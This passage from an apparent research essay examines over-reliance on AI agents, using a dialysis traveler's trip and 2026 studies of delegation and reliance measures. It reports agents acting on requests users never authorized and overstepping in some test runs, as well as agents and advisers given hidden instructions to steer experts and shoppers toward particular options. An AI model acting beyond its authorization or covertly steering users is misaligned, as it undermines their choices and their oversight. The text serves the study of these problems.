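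The dialysis patient could make the same mistake. If her earlier trips lasted a week and involved one clinic, a three-week trip involving two clinics and an insurer will produce far more correspondence, and the agent may lose track of an instruction it has always obeyed.

An agent's reliability can also depend on who writes to it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of tasks that were identical except that one contained a hazard. When the hazard was a request from a family or household member that the user had not authorized, the agents acted on it about 40% of the time. They also failed about 41% of the tasks they had passed without the hazard. A perfect record on trips the patient took alone would therefore be weak evidence that the agent will be reliable when her sister emails it to ask for an extra day in Porto.

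The agent itself may also have changed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the three harnesses and about 19% in the third. A developer who replaces the model or rewrites the harness can therefore change the error rate without changing the app's name or icon.

It is sensible for the patient to give most weight to past runs that involved something that could plausibly cause a failure this time, such as a long correspondence, a clinic that answers in Portuguese or a recent update. No past run will match her trip in every respect, and most of the thousands of runs the agent has done are irrelevant to it. People who know how agents work will be better than most travelers at judging what could cause a failure.

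### What a user can fairly infer

A good record is most useful where errors do little harm. In the earlier example, checking a hotel booking was worthwhile only if the agent got more than 42% of them wrong. Six correct bookings in a row are enough to rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence. Ruth's four trips are probably enough to justify not checking the hotels, but far from enough to justify not checking the clinics.

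A benchmark is more useful for choosing between agents than for deciding whether to check an agent's work. If two agents attempt the same tasks and one oversteps half as often, the patient has a reason to prefer that one. A bad result on a task like hers is also a good reason to check. A high score is weaker evidence that she can skip checking, because her task may differ from the ones in the test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. Two of them lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

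The agent's own confidence is easy to get but hard to interpret. If it reports that it is 99% sure of the Porto booking, she would need to know how often it is right when it gives that figure, which takes the same kind of record as before. Like the agent's summary, the figure may also rest on the mistake she is worried about. The agent's account of its own past conduct is no more reliable. When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered the rule, it said that it did and that it had violated it, but the rule had apparently dropped out of its memory until her question reminded it.

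An agent's low confidence is more useful than its high confidence, because acting on it takes little effort. If the agent is 99% sure about the Lisbon clinic and 70% sure about the Porto clinic, the patient should phone both, but Porto first.

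## How over-reliance is defined and measured

Even if a patient knew her agent's exact error rate, a researcher would still need a standard for judging whether she relied on it too much. Under the common definition, which He and colleagues also use, following wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from November, sorts each decision by whether the AI was right and whether the participant followed it.

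### Comparing answers before and after advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, pointed out a weakness in this kind of count. A person who ends up with the same answer as the AI may have followed its advice, or she may have had that answer all along. So they ask people to answer alone, show them the advice, and let them answer again. They then count only the cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, and calculate two ratios:

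Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

A person who always recognizes which answer is right scores 100% on both. Suppose the dialysis patient reads 20 emails from clinics and judges whether each one confirms a place for her:

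| First answer | AI's advice | Emails | What she does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 8 | Keeps her answer |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | Keeps her answer once, switches three times |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | Switches three times, keeps her answer three times |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Keeps her answer |

Her RAIR is 3/6, or 50%, and her RSR is 1/4, or 25%. She looks worse on a simple count, with an over-reliance rate of 83%, because she ended up agreeing with the AI on five of the six emails it got wrong. But she had already misread two of those five before she saw any advice.

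Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. RAIR was 30% without the highlights and 39% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR was about 70% in both groups.

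Without the highlighting, participants mostly kept their first answers. They switched to the AI's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but these similar rates suggest that participants hardly distinguished it from right advice. Someone who ignored the AI completely would have a perfect RSR, so neither of the two ratios means much without the other.

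### Why these measures fit delegation badly

A patient who delegates her trip planning to an agent has no initial plan of her own to compare with the agent's. If a researcher asked her to make one first, she would lose her reason for delegating. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real decisions made with AI, people don't first give an answer of their own, and that those who do may stick to it. A patient who has spent a weekend on her own itinerary will probably read the agent's more critically than one who hasn't.

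Researchers can sometimes use the answers of people without AI help as a baseline. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measures over-reliance by counting the cases in which reviewers with AI help followed a wrong recommendation and reviewers without it got the answer right. This works because both groups check the same documents against the same legal requirements. It would not work for two travelers planning three weeks in Portugal, because they would choose different clinics and dates, and researchers could not match their answers one by one.

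The ratios also assume that the user sees each piece of advice. If the agent drops a clinic without mentioning it, the patient has neither followed nor rejected its advice. Users who see only the final product also find it harder to correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the same visible fault could have many causes in the code.

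Over-reliance is hard to measure when a plan is partly right. If one bad booking makes a whole plan wrong, most long plans are wrong, and nearly everyone who uses one counts as over-relying. Scoring each step separately avoids this but misses errors in how the steps fit together, such as a late flight before an early session.

Users can also repair a plan. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong at first and the person then found the right answer, because they regard this as collaboration. That is reasonable for hotel reviews, but a patient who reads a faulty itinerary and fixes it is overseeing her agent as she should, and the ratios leave out her case. The survey also cites a 2026 framework by Mishra and Schoeffer for advice that offers a set or range of answers, but an itinerary has far more structure than such advice.

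A single score may be too crude to measure reliance when people delegate tasks. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks they might give an agent. In their own words, many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they stayed involved or kept the final say. Such a user might rely heavily on the agent to make bookings but very little to decide which ones to make.

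Researchers can instead look at how the user treated the agent's work. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) suggests that over-reliance could mean accepting an agent's results and summaries as assurance without challenging them sufficiently. This definition fits a patient who reads only the itinerary, and researchers can apply it without the user's initial answer or a list of correct answers. But it doesn't specify how much challenge is sufficient, so they would still need something like the reliance threshold.

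### Relying at the wrong rate and in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define over-reliance by comparing a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The person has her own answer, sees the AI's, and chooses between them. Her reliance level is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

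γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer)

The ideal decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases that look like the present one, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. This decision-maker's average payoff is the rational benchmark, and their reliance level is the appropriate one. A person over-relies if their reliance is above that level and under-relies if it is below. Guo and colleagues also calculate a baseline, which is the better of the payoffs from always following the AI and always following the person.

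Suppose the patient and the AI disagree about 100 clinic emails. Sixty are in Portuguese, which she reads badly, and the AI is right about 54 of them. The other 40 refer to phone calls she made that the AI has no record of, and it is right about only 12 of those emails. Each right answer earns one point.

| How she chooses | Emails on which she follows the AI | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
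| Always trusts her own reading | 0 | 34 |
| Always follows the AI (baseline) | 100 | 66 |
| Follows it on the Portuguese emails only (benchmark) | 60 | 82 |
| Follows it on all the Portuguese emails and 20 others | 80 | 74 |
| Follows it on 50 Portuguese emails and 30 others | 80 | 62 |

If the last row describes what the patient does, she over-relies, because she follows the AI 80% of the time and the appropriate level is 60%. She scores 20 points below the benchmark. Someone who also followed the AI on 80 emails, but picked them as well as possible, would score 74, which is eight points below the benchmark. The patient therefore loses eight points by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses the other 12 by following it on the wrong emails, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline,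 here 16 points, which gives a reliance loss of 0.5 and a discrimination loss of 0.75.

The split helps in choosing a remedy. Telling the patient the AI's overall accuracy might lower her reliance level, but it wouldn't help her see which emails the AI is likely to misread.

It also resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in published experiments. The patient seems to have relied on the AI too little, because she would have done better by following it every time, but also too much, because she followed wrong advice 26 times and rejected right advice only 12 times. She did follow it too often, but most of her loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad.

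*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses a similar split, from signal detection theory, to study how people decide with AI help. It separates sensitivity, or how well a person tells two kinds of case apart, from their general readiness to say yes. Sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A sensitivity of zero means the person can't tell the two kinds apart. In the hotel-review trial, if we count a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm, sensitivity was about 0.04 without the highlighted words and 0.23 with them.

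Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, so their framework can account for the size of an error. If the AI has a 51% chance of being right and the person 49%, relying on the person instead of the AI reduces the expected payoff only slightly. The payoffs can also reflect that mistaking an automatic reply for a confirmation could put the patient in the hospital, which changes the appropriate level of reliance.

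The framework still assumes that the person has an answer of her own. For a delegated plan, one could replace the choice between two answers with a choice between using a booking as it stands and checking it first. With the agent that gets 1% of bookings wrong and the same costs as in the reliance threshold, the benchmark user checks the nine dialysis sessions but not the two hotels, at an expected cost of about $1,480. A user who checks only the two hotels has an expected cost of about $4,620. If she had checked two of the sessions instead, it would have been about $3,830. So about $2,350 of her excess cost comes from checking too little and $790 from checking the wrong bookings. A researcher can calculate this before the trip, but only with a good estimate of the agent's error rate.

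### Bad luck and good luck

Suppose Ruth phones the Lisbon clinic about a session and then writes to its head nurse. Both mistakenly tell her she has a place, and she arrives to find no machine free. Carla contacts nobody, and all nine of her sessions are in order. If over-reliance means following wrong advice, Ruth over-relied and Carla didn't, even though only Ruth checked.

A definition based on outcomes misclassifies both Ruth and Carla. On the earlier figures, Ruth's two checks left a 0.04% chance of an error in that session, too low to justify a third check. Carla left a 1% chance of an error in every session, well above the threshold for phoning. About 91% of travelers who did what Carla did would also find all nine sessions in order, so the definition would count most of them as relying appropriately.

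Outcomes are more informative over many decisions, because luck tends to even out. If participants follow wrong advice far more often than the benchmark user would, something is probably wrong with how they rely on it. Researchers who judge by outcomes also don't have to decide what a participant could have known, which is open to dispute; someone could argue, for instance, that Ruth should have asked the clinic for a written schedule. But for a single trip, what she knew and could have checked is much better evidence than whether a machine was free.

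### Choices with no right answer

If an agent picks a Lisbon hotel near the clinic over one near the river, there may be no error to find. A researcher can still measure how much the agent influenced the user's choice by randomizing which hotel it favors. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) notes that research on reliance has mostly studied how users come to trust a system, and less often whether a particular recommendation warrants reliance.

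*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) measured over-reliance among 50 professional analysts who used an AI coding agent to evaluate a farming program. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). Analysts who made up their own minds would choose the agent's option half the time, but these analysts chose it 86% of the time.

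Some of those matches would have happened anyway. If f is the share of choices that match the agent's preference and p is the share that would match by chance, the agent's preference settled

(f − p) / (1 − p)

of the choices, provided that it had no effect on the rest. For the analysts this is 0.36/0.5, or 72%.

The same method works for shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. People who used an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books higher chose one 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. People who used a chat agent told to promote those books chose one 61.2% of the time. By the formula, the promotion determined the choice for about half of the chat group, yet only 22.3% of them reported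 noticing any bias. Asking people whether the agent had steered them would therefore have missed most of its influence.

Influence isn't always over-reliance, though. Salvi and colleagues also let people swap their book for a dollar, and those the agent had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. If two hotels are equally good, letting the agent choose saves the patient an evening. Deferring becomes a problem when the agent's preference serves someone else or conflicts with hers. The method also measures a group, so it can't show whether a particular analyst or shopper deferred.

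### What experiments have measured so far

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Ten used the common definition, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition. The other two measured whether the AI's influence made the person's final decision better or worse.

These definitions can classify the same event differently. If a person's first answer, the AI's advice and her final answer are all wrong, the common definition counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Over-reliance rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable. The studies also used different measures. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance.

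Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants for a first answer, and 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers. Seven used a simulated AI system. Most of the tasks had a fixed right answer and a simple choice between following the advice and rejecting it, and few studies followed people over time. Raees and Papangelis call for new measures for generative AI, whose output often has no single right answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, appeared after their search ended in December 2025 and still uses the two older ratios. This research is good evidence about people who receive advice one question at a time, but much weaker evidence about people who have an agent plan a three-week trip.

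### Trust ratings and actual reliance

A questionnaire about trust is far easier to run than these experiments, but it doesn't measure reliance. In the hotel-review trial, highlighting words made people more willing to switch to correct advice, yet their average trust in the AI was about the same with highlighting (4.40 out of 7) as without it (4.45).

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies and concludes that when people's stated trust in AI falls, their reliance on it often doesn't fall as much. Only two of the six provide direct evidence for this. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants' trust ratings fell more than their reliance did after they saw the AI make errors. In one by Fahnenstich and colleagues, higher risk affected participants' stated trust more than their reliance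 on the AI. The other four studies didn't measure how behavior changed.

There is also a little evidence from AI agents. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals analyzing data with an agent. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident and found the work less taxing, but reviewers didn't rate their work more highly. What participants said about delegating also often differed from what they did. Twenty people are too few for firm conclusions about trust and work quality, but this mismatch is a good reason to observe what users do.

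A researcher could record whether the dialysis patient opened the clinic's email, phoned the clinic, and paid extra for refundable flights. The bet described earlier would reveal how likely she thinks a botched session is, which helps to interpret that record. If she puts the chance at 5% and could phone the clinic but doesn't, she is relying on the agent more than her own estimate justifies, however she rates her trust in it.

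### Judging reliance after a disaster

A terrible outcome does not by itself prove over-reliance. In February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children. The United States and Israel had just gone to war with Iran, and Maven, an AI-enabled military system from Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

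Palantir's claim about its software and the officials' claim of over-reliance could both be true. A program can process an outdated record as intended, and officers can then rely on the result without checking the record's age. A software fault, meanwhile, wouldn't prove over-reliance if the officers had made every check that the danger to civilians called for.

To decide, investigators would have to find out what the officers saw, how often similar targets had turned out to be wrong, and what checks they had time to make. The pace of the strikes suggests haste, but many teams may have worked in parallel on targets chosen earlier, so investigators couldn't tell from the pace alone how long anyone spent on this target. The reported warnings could be stronger evidence. If someone had raised a doubt about this building and officers could have looked into it, going ahead without doing so would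 be hard to defend when a mistake could kill so many people. It would still be unclear whether they had relied too much on the AI, the old intelligence or both.

Investigators would also learn from the strikes that hit their intended targets. If officers checked those targets no more carefully than they checked the school, they took the same kind of risk each time, and at the school it led to disaster.

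## Whether users take agents' reliability for granted

The most useful experiments with users of AI agents were not designed to test whether people take the agents' reliability for granted. Researchers have asked users whether they trust an agent's plan, counted how often they go along with its preferences, and listened to them think aloud as they worked. Each method gives some indirect evidence of what users assumed. The two most informative studies are He and colleagues' experiment with everyday errands and the Anthropic trial with 50 professional analysts.

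### Six errands

He and colleagues recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person gave six errands to the simulated plan-then-execute agent described earlier. One group of 63 left both the planning and the execution to the agent. A second group of 64 had to use the agent's plan as it stood but could approve or change each action. A third group of 61 could edit the plan but not the actions, and the remaining 60 could do both.

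After the planning stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5 and counted a yes as correct only if the plan had the top grade, and a no as correct only if the grade was lower. On the three tasks where the agent had drafted a sound plan, participants judged correctly in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the task and the group. On the three where the draft was faulty, they judged correctly in only 3% to 27%.

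People may have trusted nearly every plan, which would explain this result more simply than an ability to recognize sound plans but not faulty ones. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, an average of 87% of people trusted the sound plans, and the same share trusted the faulty ones. Someone who trusted seven out of eight plans without reading them would have judged them about as well.

The results for the group that left everything to the agent show how little their trust depended on what the agent could do:

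| Errand | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result | Judged the result correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency trades | Faulty | 89% | 0% | 48% |
| Credit card payment | Faulty | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| Television repair | Faulty | 90% | 44% | 51% |
| Alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Return flight | Sound | 87% | 98% | 89% |
| Week in Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 37% |

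The faults were hard to see. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, but the agent put both trades under one top-level step and carried out only the first. Both trades appear in the plan, so it looks complete to anyone who has forgotten that each step should contain only one action. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, and the repair plan ended with a step for which the agent had no tool. People who trusted these plans may have read them carefully but not known enough about the agent to notice the faults.

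The trip to Japan is the closest of the six to the dialysis trip, and the agent failed at it differently. Its plan was fine, but it then usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the user's request. He and colleagues scored trust in this plan as good judgment, although the plan led to a correct result only 6% of the time. They scored trust in the credit card plan as bad judgment, although the agent usually made the payment correctly. These scores are therefore a poor measure of how well people predicted the outcome. Participants do no better when their trust is compared with results, since it stayed between 79% and 94% while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

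People became more critical once they could see what the agent had done. Only 11% of this group doubted the currency plan, but 48% doubted the execution, which left out one of the two trades. The rest still trusted it. For the Japan trip, 63% misjudged the result. Only 6% of the results were correct, so at least 57% of the group must have trusted a wrong itinerary.

### Editing without better judgment

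He et al. expected people who worked on a plan to look at it more critically, as programmers do when they search for bugs. This didn't happen. The average share of correct judgments about plans was 50% or 51% in all four groups. Participants who could edit the plans were less confident in them, but no better at judging which ones to trust.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene in the execution, 114 did so at least once. But they often changed the wrong things. Editing raised the success rate on the currency trades from zero to between 10% and 13%, because a few people noticed that they had to split the step. It also spoiled sound plans. The agent set the alarms correctly in 89% to 95% of cases when nobody could edit the plan, and in 75% to 82% when people could. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left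 the default plans (they looked fine)," which was the better approach for the alarms.

Intervening during execution was more useful. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, approving each action raised the success rate on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%. More than three quarters of these trips still failed, even though the agent had shown the user every action before taking it.

People who had used automatic assistants more, or who tended to trust technology, were slightly worse than others at judging the results of the execution, with correlations of about −0.2 for both. These correlations are weak, but they don't support the hope that people will learn to judge agents well just by using them.

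### Stakes and faults in the same errands

Every errand that the pilot group had rated as high-risk had a faulty plan, and every low-risk errand had a sound one. If people had trusted the high-risk plans less, either the risk or the faults could have been the reason. Both should have made people warier of the three high-risk errands, but the groups that couldn't edit the plans trusted both kinds equally. This suggests that neither the risk nor the faults had much effect, but it doesn't prove it, because the errands differed in other ways too. For example, a plan for trading currency may look more professional than a plan for setting an alarm.

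The stakes were also low for everyone. The money in the tasks was simulated, and participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. Even someone who would be very careful with 10,000 real euros had little reason to be careful in the study.

People who considered an errand riskier tended to trust the agent's plan less (a correlation of −0.29) and to feel less confident about it (−0.53). Perceiving more risk may make people doubt an agent, or some participants may simply have been more nervous than others and given gloomier answers to every question. To find out how stakes affect trust, researchers would have to give people the same errand with a large or small possible loss and a sound or faulty plan, in every combination.

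### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Experts might be expected to take agents' reliability less for granted. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested that assumption with specialists in causal inference, the practice of working out from data whether one thing caused another.

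The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to extend an advisory program to all its farms or end it. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to a Chinese report on the trial, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Turner lists three choices about method that the analysts had to make besides how to measure crop yield: whether to compare farms' levels of output or the changes over time, whether to assess all members or only the enrolled farms, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

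The agent had hidden instructions to favor a particular option in each decision. It also had to argue honestly, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly favored the other option. According to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions, and it rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

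The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Many of them probably had no opinion until they heard the agent's. But when an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Analysts switched only about 7% of the time when the agent agreed with them, so few would have changed their minds anyway. Neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

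The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if their agent favored it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each analyst made four decisions about method but only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on recommendations and could easily have missed a real effect. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, because the four choices shaped each analyst's estimate of the productivity gain, which could then be compared with the board's threshold to decide what to recommend. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

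The same thing could happen to the dialysis patient. Even if she decides for herself whether a week in Porto is practical, she will base that decision on the clinics the agent selected.

Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent when they justified their choices, while 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The rarity of mentions is weaker evidence of self-deception than it seems, because analysts explaining why they measured yield per hectare should give a reason for using hectares, whoever thought of it first. The copied wording is stronger evidence, since it suggests that some analysts never worked the argument out for themselves.

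### Deference where neither option is wrong

Both options in each decision were defensible, so the trial shows that the analysts deferred to the agent, not that they made mistakes by doing so.

Analyses done with the agent even seem to have been better. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison was not randomized. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, and the trial randomized only what the agent would favor, so the people who worked without AI may have been less skilled or less motivated. The gap is large enough that the agent probably did help, but how much is unknown.

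If the agent's help was real, an analyst was fairly safe in assuming it would write sound code. But its coding skill gave analysts little reason to accept its preferred measure of yield without question. Dev, the traveler who relied on the agent for hotels but not for clinics, would distinguish between these assumptions, but few of the analysts seem to have done so. Whether it is reasonable to assume the code is sound also depends on how much harm an error would do. A 6% rate of serious flaws may be tolerable in a first draft, but it is 40 times the threshold at which the patient should phone a clinic.

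Deference can also do harm that no single user would notice. KIberblick reports that an agent without assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts defer to the same agent, their studies will tend to agree, and readers may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

The trial probably overstates how much people defer to ordinary agents, because its agent had instructions to take a side. The analysts were also new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the gap between 86% and 50% is too large to depend much on the details of the analysis.

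Another experiment, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), shows that people also follow AI advice into clearly worse choices. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 people financial or emotional decisions with four options, one of them designed to be the best. In the financial decisions, AI advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option shifted people's preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points. Between 79% and 87% of participants in these decisions still called those advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. However, the participants were asking for advice and made each choice themselves. A user who delegates sees less of what the agent does, which might make her more suspicious or give her fewer reasons for suspicion.

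### Professionals short of time

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* looks more closely at how people hand over a task. The 20 participants worked at a large technology company as designers, product managers, software engineers or data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model with a coding agent that would predict which employees will leave a company. The data set they were given didn't record who had left, and the written brief pointed this out.

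An agent given only the brief would use certain measurements to construct a stand-in for the missing record of who had left, then predict the stand-in from the same measurements. The resulting model appeared to be about 90% accurate, but the figure was meaningless because the reasoning was circular. Eleven of the 15 trained models that participants submitted had this flaw. Afterward, eight of the 20 participants couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, although all 20 had received the brief.

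Several participants resemble the four travelers. P19, a designer, had the lowest trust in AI of anyone in the study. She said she felt uncomfortable asking the agent to do things she couldn't do herself, and added, "But I need to." She finished 63% of the task and rated her success and confidence at one out of five. Like Owen, she acted on work she doubted. P16, a senior data scientist, was more like Carla. He handed the work to several agents at once, chose not to look at their intermediate reasoning, and ran out of time before he could review the result.

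Participants with a low opinion of AI didn't always pay closer attention. Two other designers, one among the more skeptical participants and one among the more trusting, submitted notebooks that covered everything the task asked for, but neither could answer any of the questions about their contents.

Participants who understood their work well had completed only 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the rest. A data scientist who answered every question correctly had finished an eighth of it. The half-hour limit probably explains much of this, since the company gives real job applicants several days for the same task. Participants may have had no way to finish except by letting the agent do the work without checking it. One participant said that if he had to present the result to his company's leaders and answer for it, "I would not just one-shot it," meaning he wouldn't let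 the agent do everything from a single instruction. He was describing an assumption he would make in one context but not in another, much as Bratman does with his building costs. But since participants' words and actions often differed, his remark is better evidence of how he thinks he should work than of how he does.

### Experienced users and what people say they want

Usage data suggest that people don't simply stop paying attention as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing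 technical information.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have moved from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that these users catch as much as before. Someone who approves every action can object when asked for approval, and so has less need to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session.

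Programmers can usually intervene late without much harm. In a separate sample covering many kinds of agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. But a patient who lets her agent run and steps in when something looks wrong may find that it has already paid for the flights. In the same sample, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where more could go wrong.

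*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) puts more of the blame on the products. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that companies tell users to double-check an agent's work without giving them the means to do it, and that long use of AI weakens the skills that checking requires. If they are right, developers partly cause users' inattention. Theirs is a position paper that draws on earlier research, so it can't show how many users have stopped paying attention.

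People say they want to stay in charge, but they may still use that control badly. In the survey of 289 American adults mentioned earlier, many wanted the final say even over tasks they would mostly hand to an agent. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, draws on interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify and keep under human control. The analysts in the Anthropic trial, however, had the final say on every decision and nearly always chose what the agent favored.

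### Acceptance, belief or inattention

People who go ahead with an agent's work may believe it is sound, may assume it is despite their doubts, or may never have considered whether it is. The studies contain some evidence for each.

The errand tasks best fit the idea that users believe agents are reliable rather than take it for granted, since most participants said they trusted the plans. But they said so when researchers asked, and a participant might well say they trust a tidy plan without having thought about it before. That would explain why trust was equally high for sound and faulty plans.

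Inattention can't fully explain the agent's influence in the Anthropic trial. By the formula given earlier, the agent's preference settled about 72% of the decisions about method. In 39% of decisions, the analysts showed no engagement, meaning they neither took a side nor asked for alternatives. Even if the agent settled all of those, it must also have settled at least 33% of all decisions where the analyst had engaged. Some of that engagement may have been slight, but an analyst who states a view and then changes it after hearing an argument is paying attention. She has either been persuaded or decided that the point isn't worth arguing, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which.

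Clear cases of acceptance without belief are rare, and the best example is a single participant, P19. The time limit in her study may have led others to do the same, but nobody asked them how likely they thought it was that the agent had made a serious mistake. An analyst who adopts the agent's measure of yield for the purposes of a report also accepts something in Bratman's sense, but she accepts a claim about how to measure yield, which doesn't require assuming that the agent is reliable.

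The evidence suggests that many users go ahead as if an agent's work were good enough without having learned much about that particular piece of work, and that their willingness to do so depends surprisingly little on its quality. For most of them, this looks more like Nguyen's unquestioning attitude than a deliberate choice to reason from the premise that the work is good enough. They aren't completely passive, since they edit plans, interrupt agents and sometimes argue with them.

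None of this shows what people do when an error could seriously hurt them. The participants risked losing only a few pence, half an hour's work or some reputation in a research exercise. The dialysis patient might take just as much for granted as they did, or she might be frightened enough to phone to check.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could recruit several hundred people who are planning real trips and give each an itinerary from an agent. They would record who contacts a hotel or clinic to confirm a booking before paying for anything that depends on it. This behavior would be the main result, so participants would not have to rate their trust beforehand.

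One group would receive only the itinerary. A second would also have to tick which bookings they had confirmed themselves. That question gives no information about the agent's reliability, so if it prompts many people to call and confirm their bookings, they probably hadn't thought about checking. A third group would get the same question and an offer to have someone make all the calls for free. If many more people have their bookings checked in this group than in the second, the effort of checking had held them back. A fourth group would get the question and a report that the agent often mistakes automatic replies for confirmations. The report should mainly affect people who had believed the agent was reliable.

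The researchers would also need the bet described earlier to distinguish people who believe the agent is reliable from those who doubt it. They should offer the bet only after recording whether each person checked. Someone who puts the chance of a serious error at 25%, but went ahead without checking or preparing for one, was relying on a premise she didn't believe.

To separate the effects of stakes and faults, the researchers would vary both at random within every group. An unnoticed error would cost half of the participants $5 of their payment and the other half $200. Half of the itineraries would contain a fault, a booking backed only by an automatic reply. People who weigh the costs of error should check more when $200 is at stake, whether or not their itinerary contains a fault, while people who have stopped asking whether the agent is reliable should check about equally often at either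 amount.

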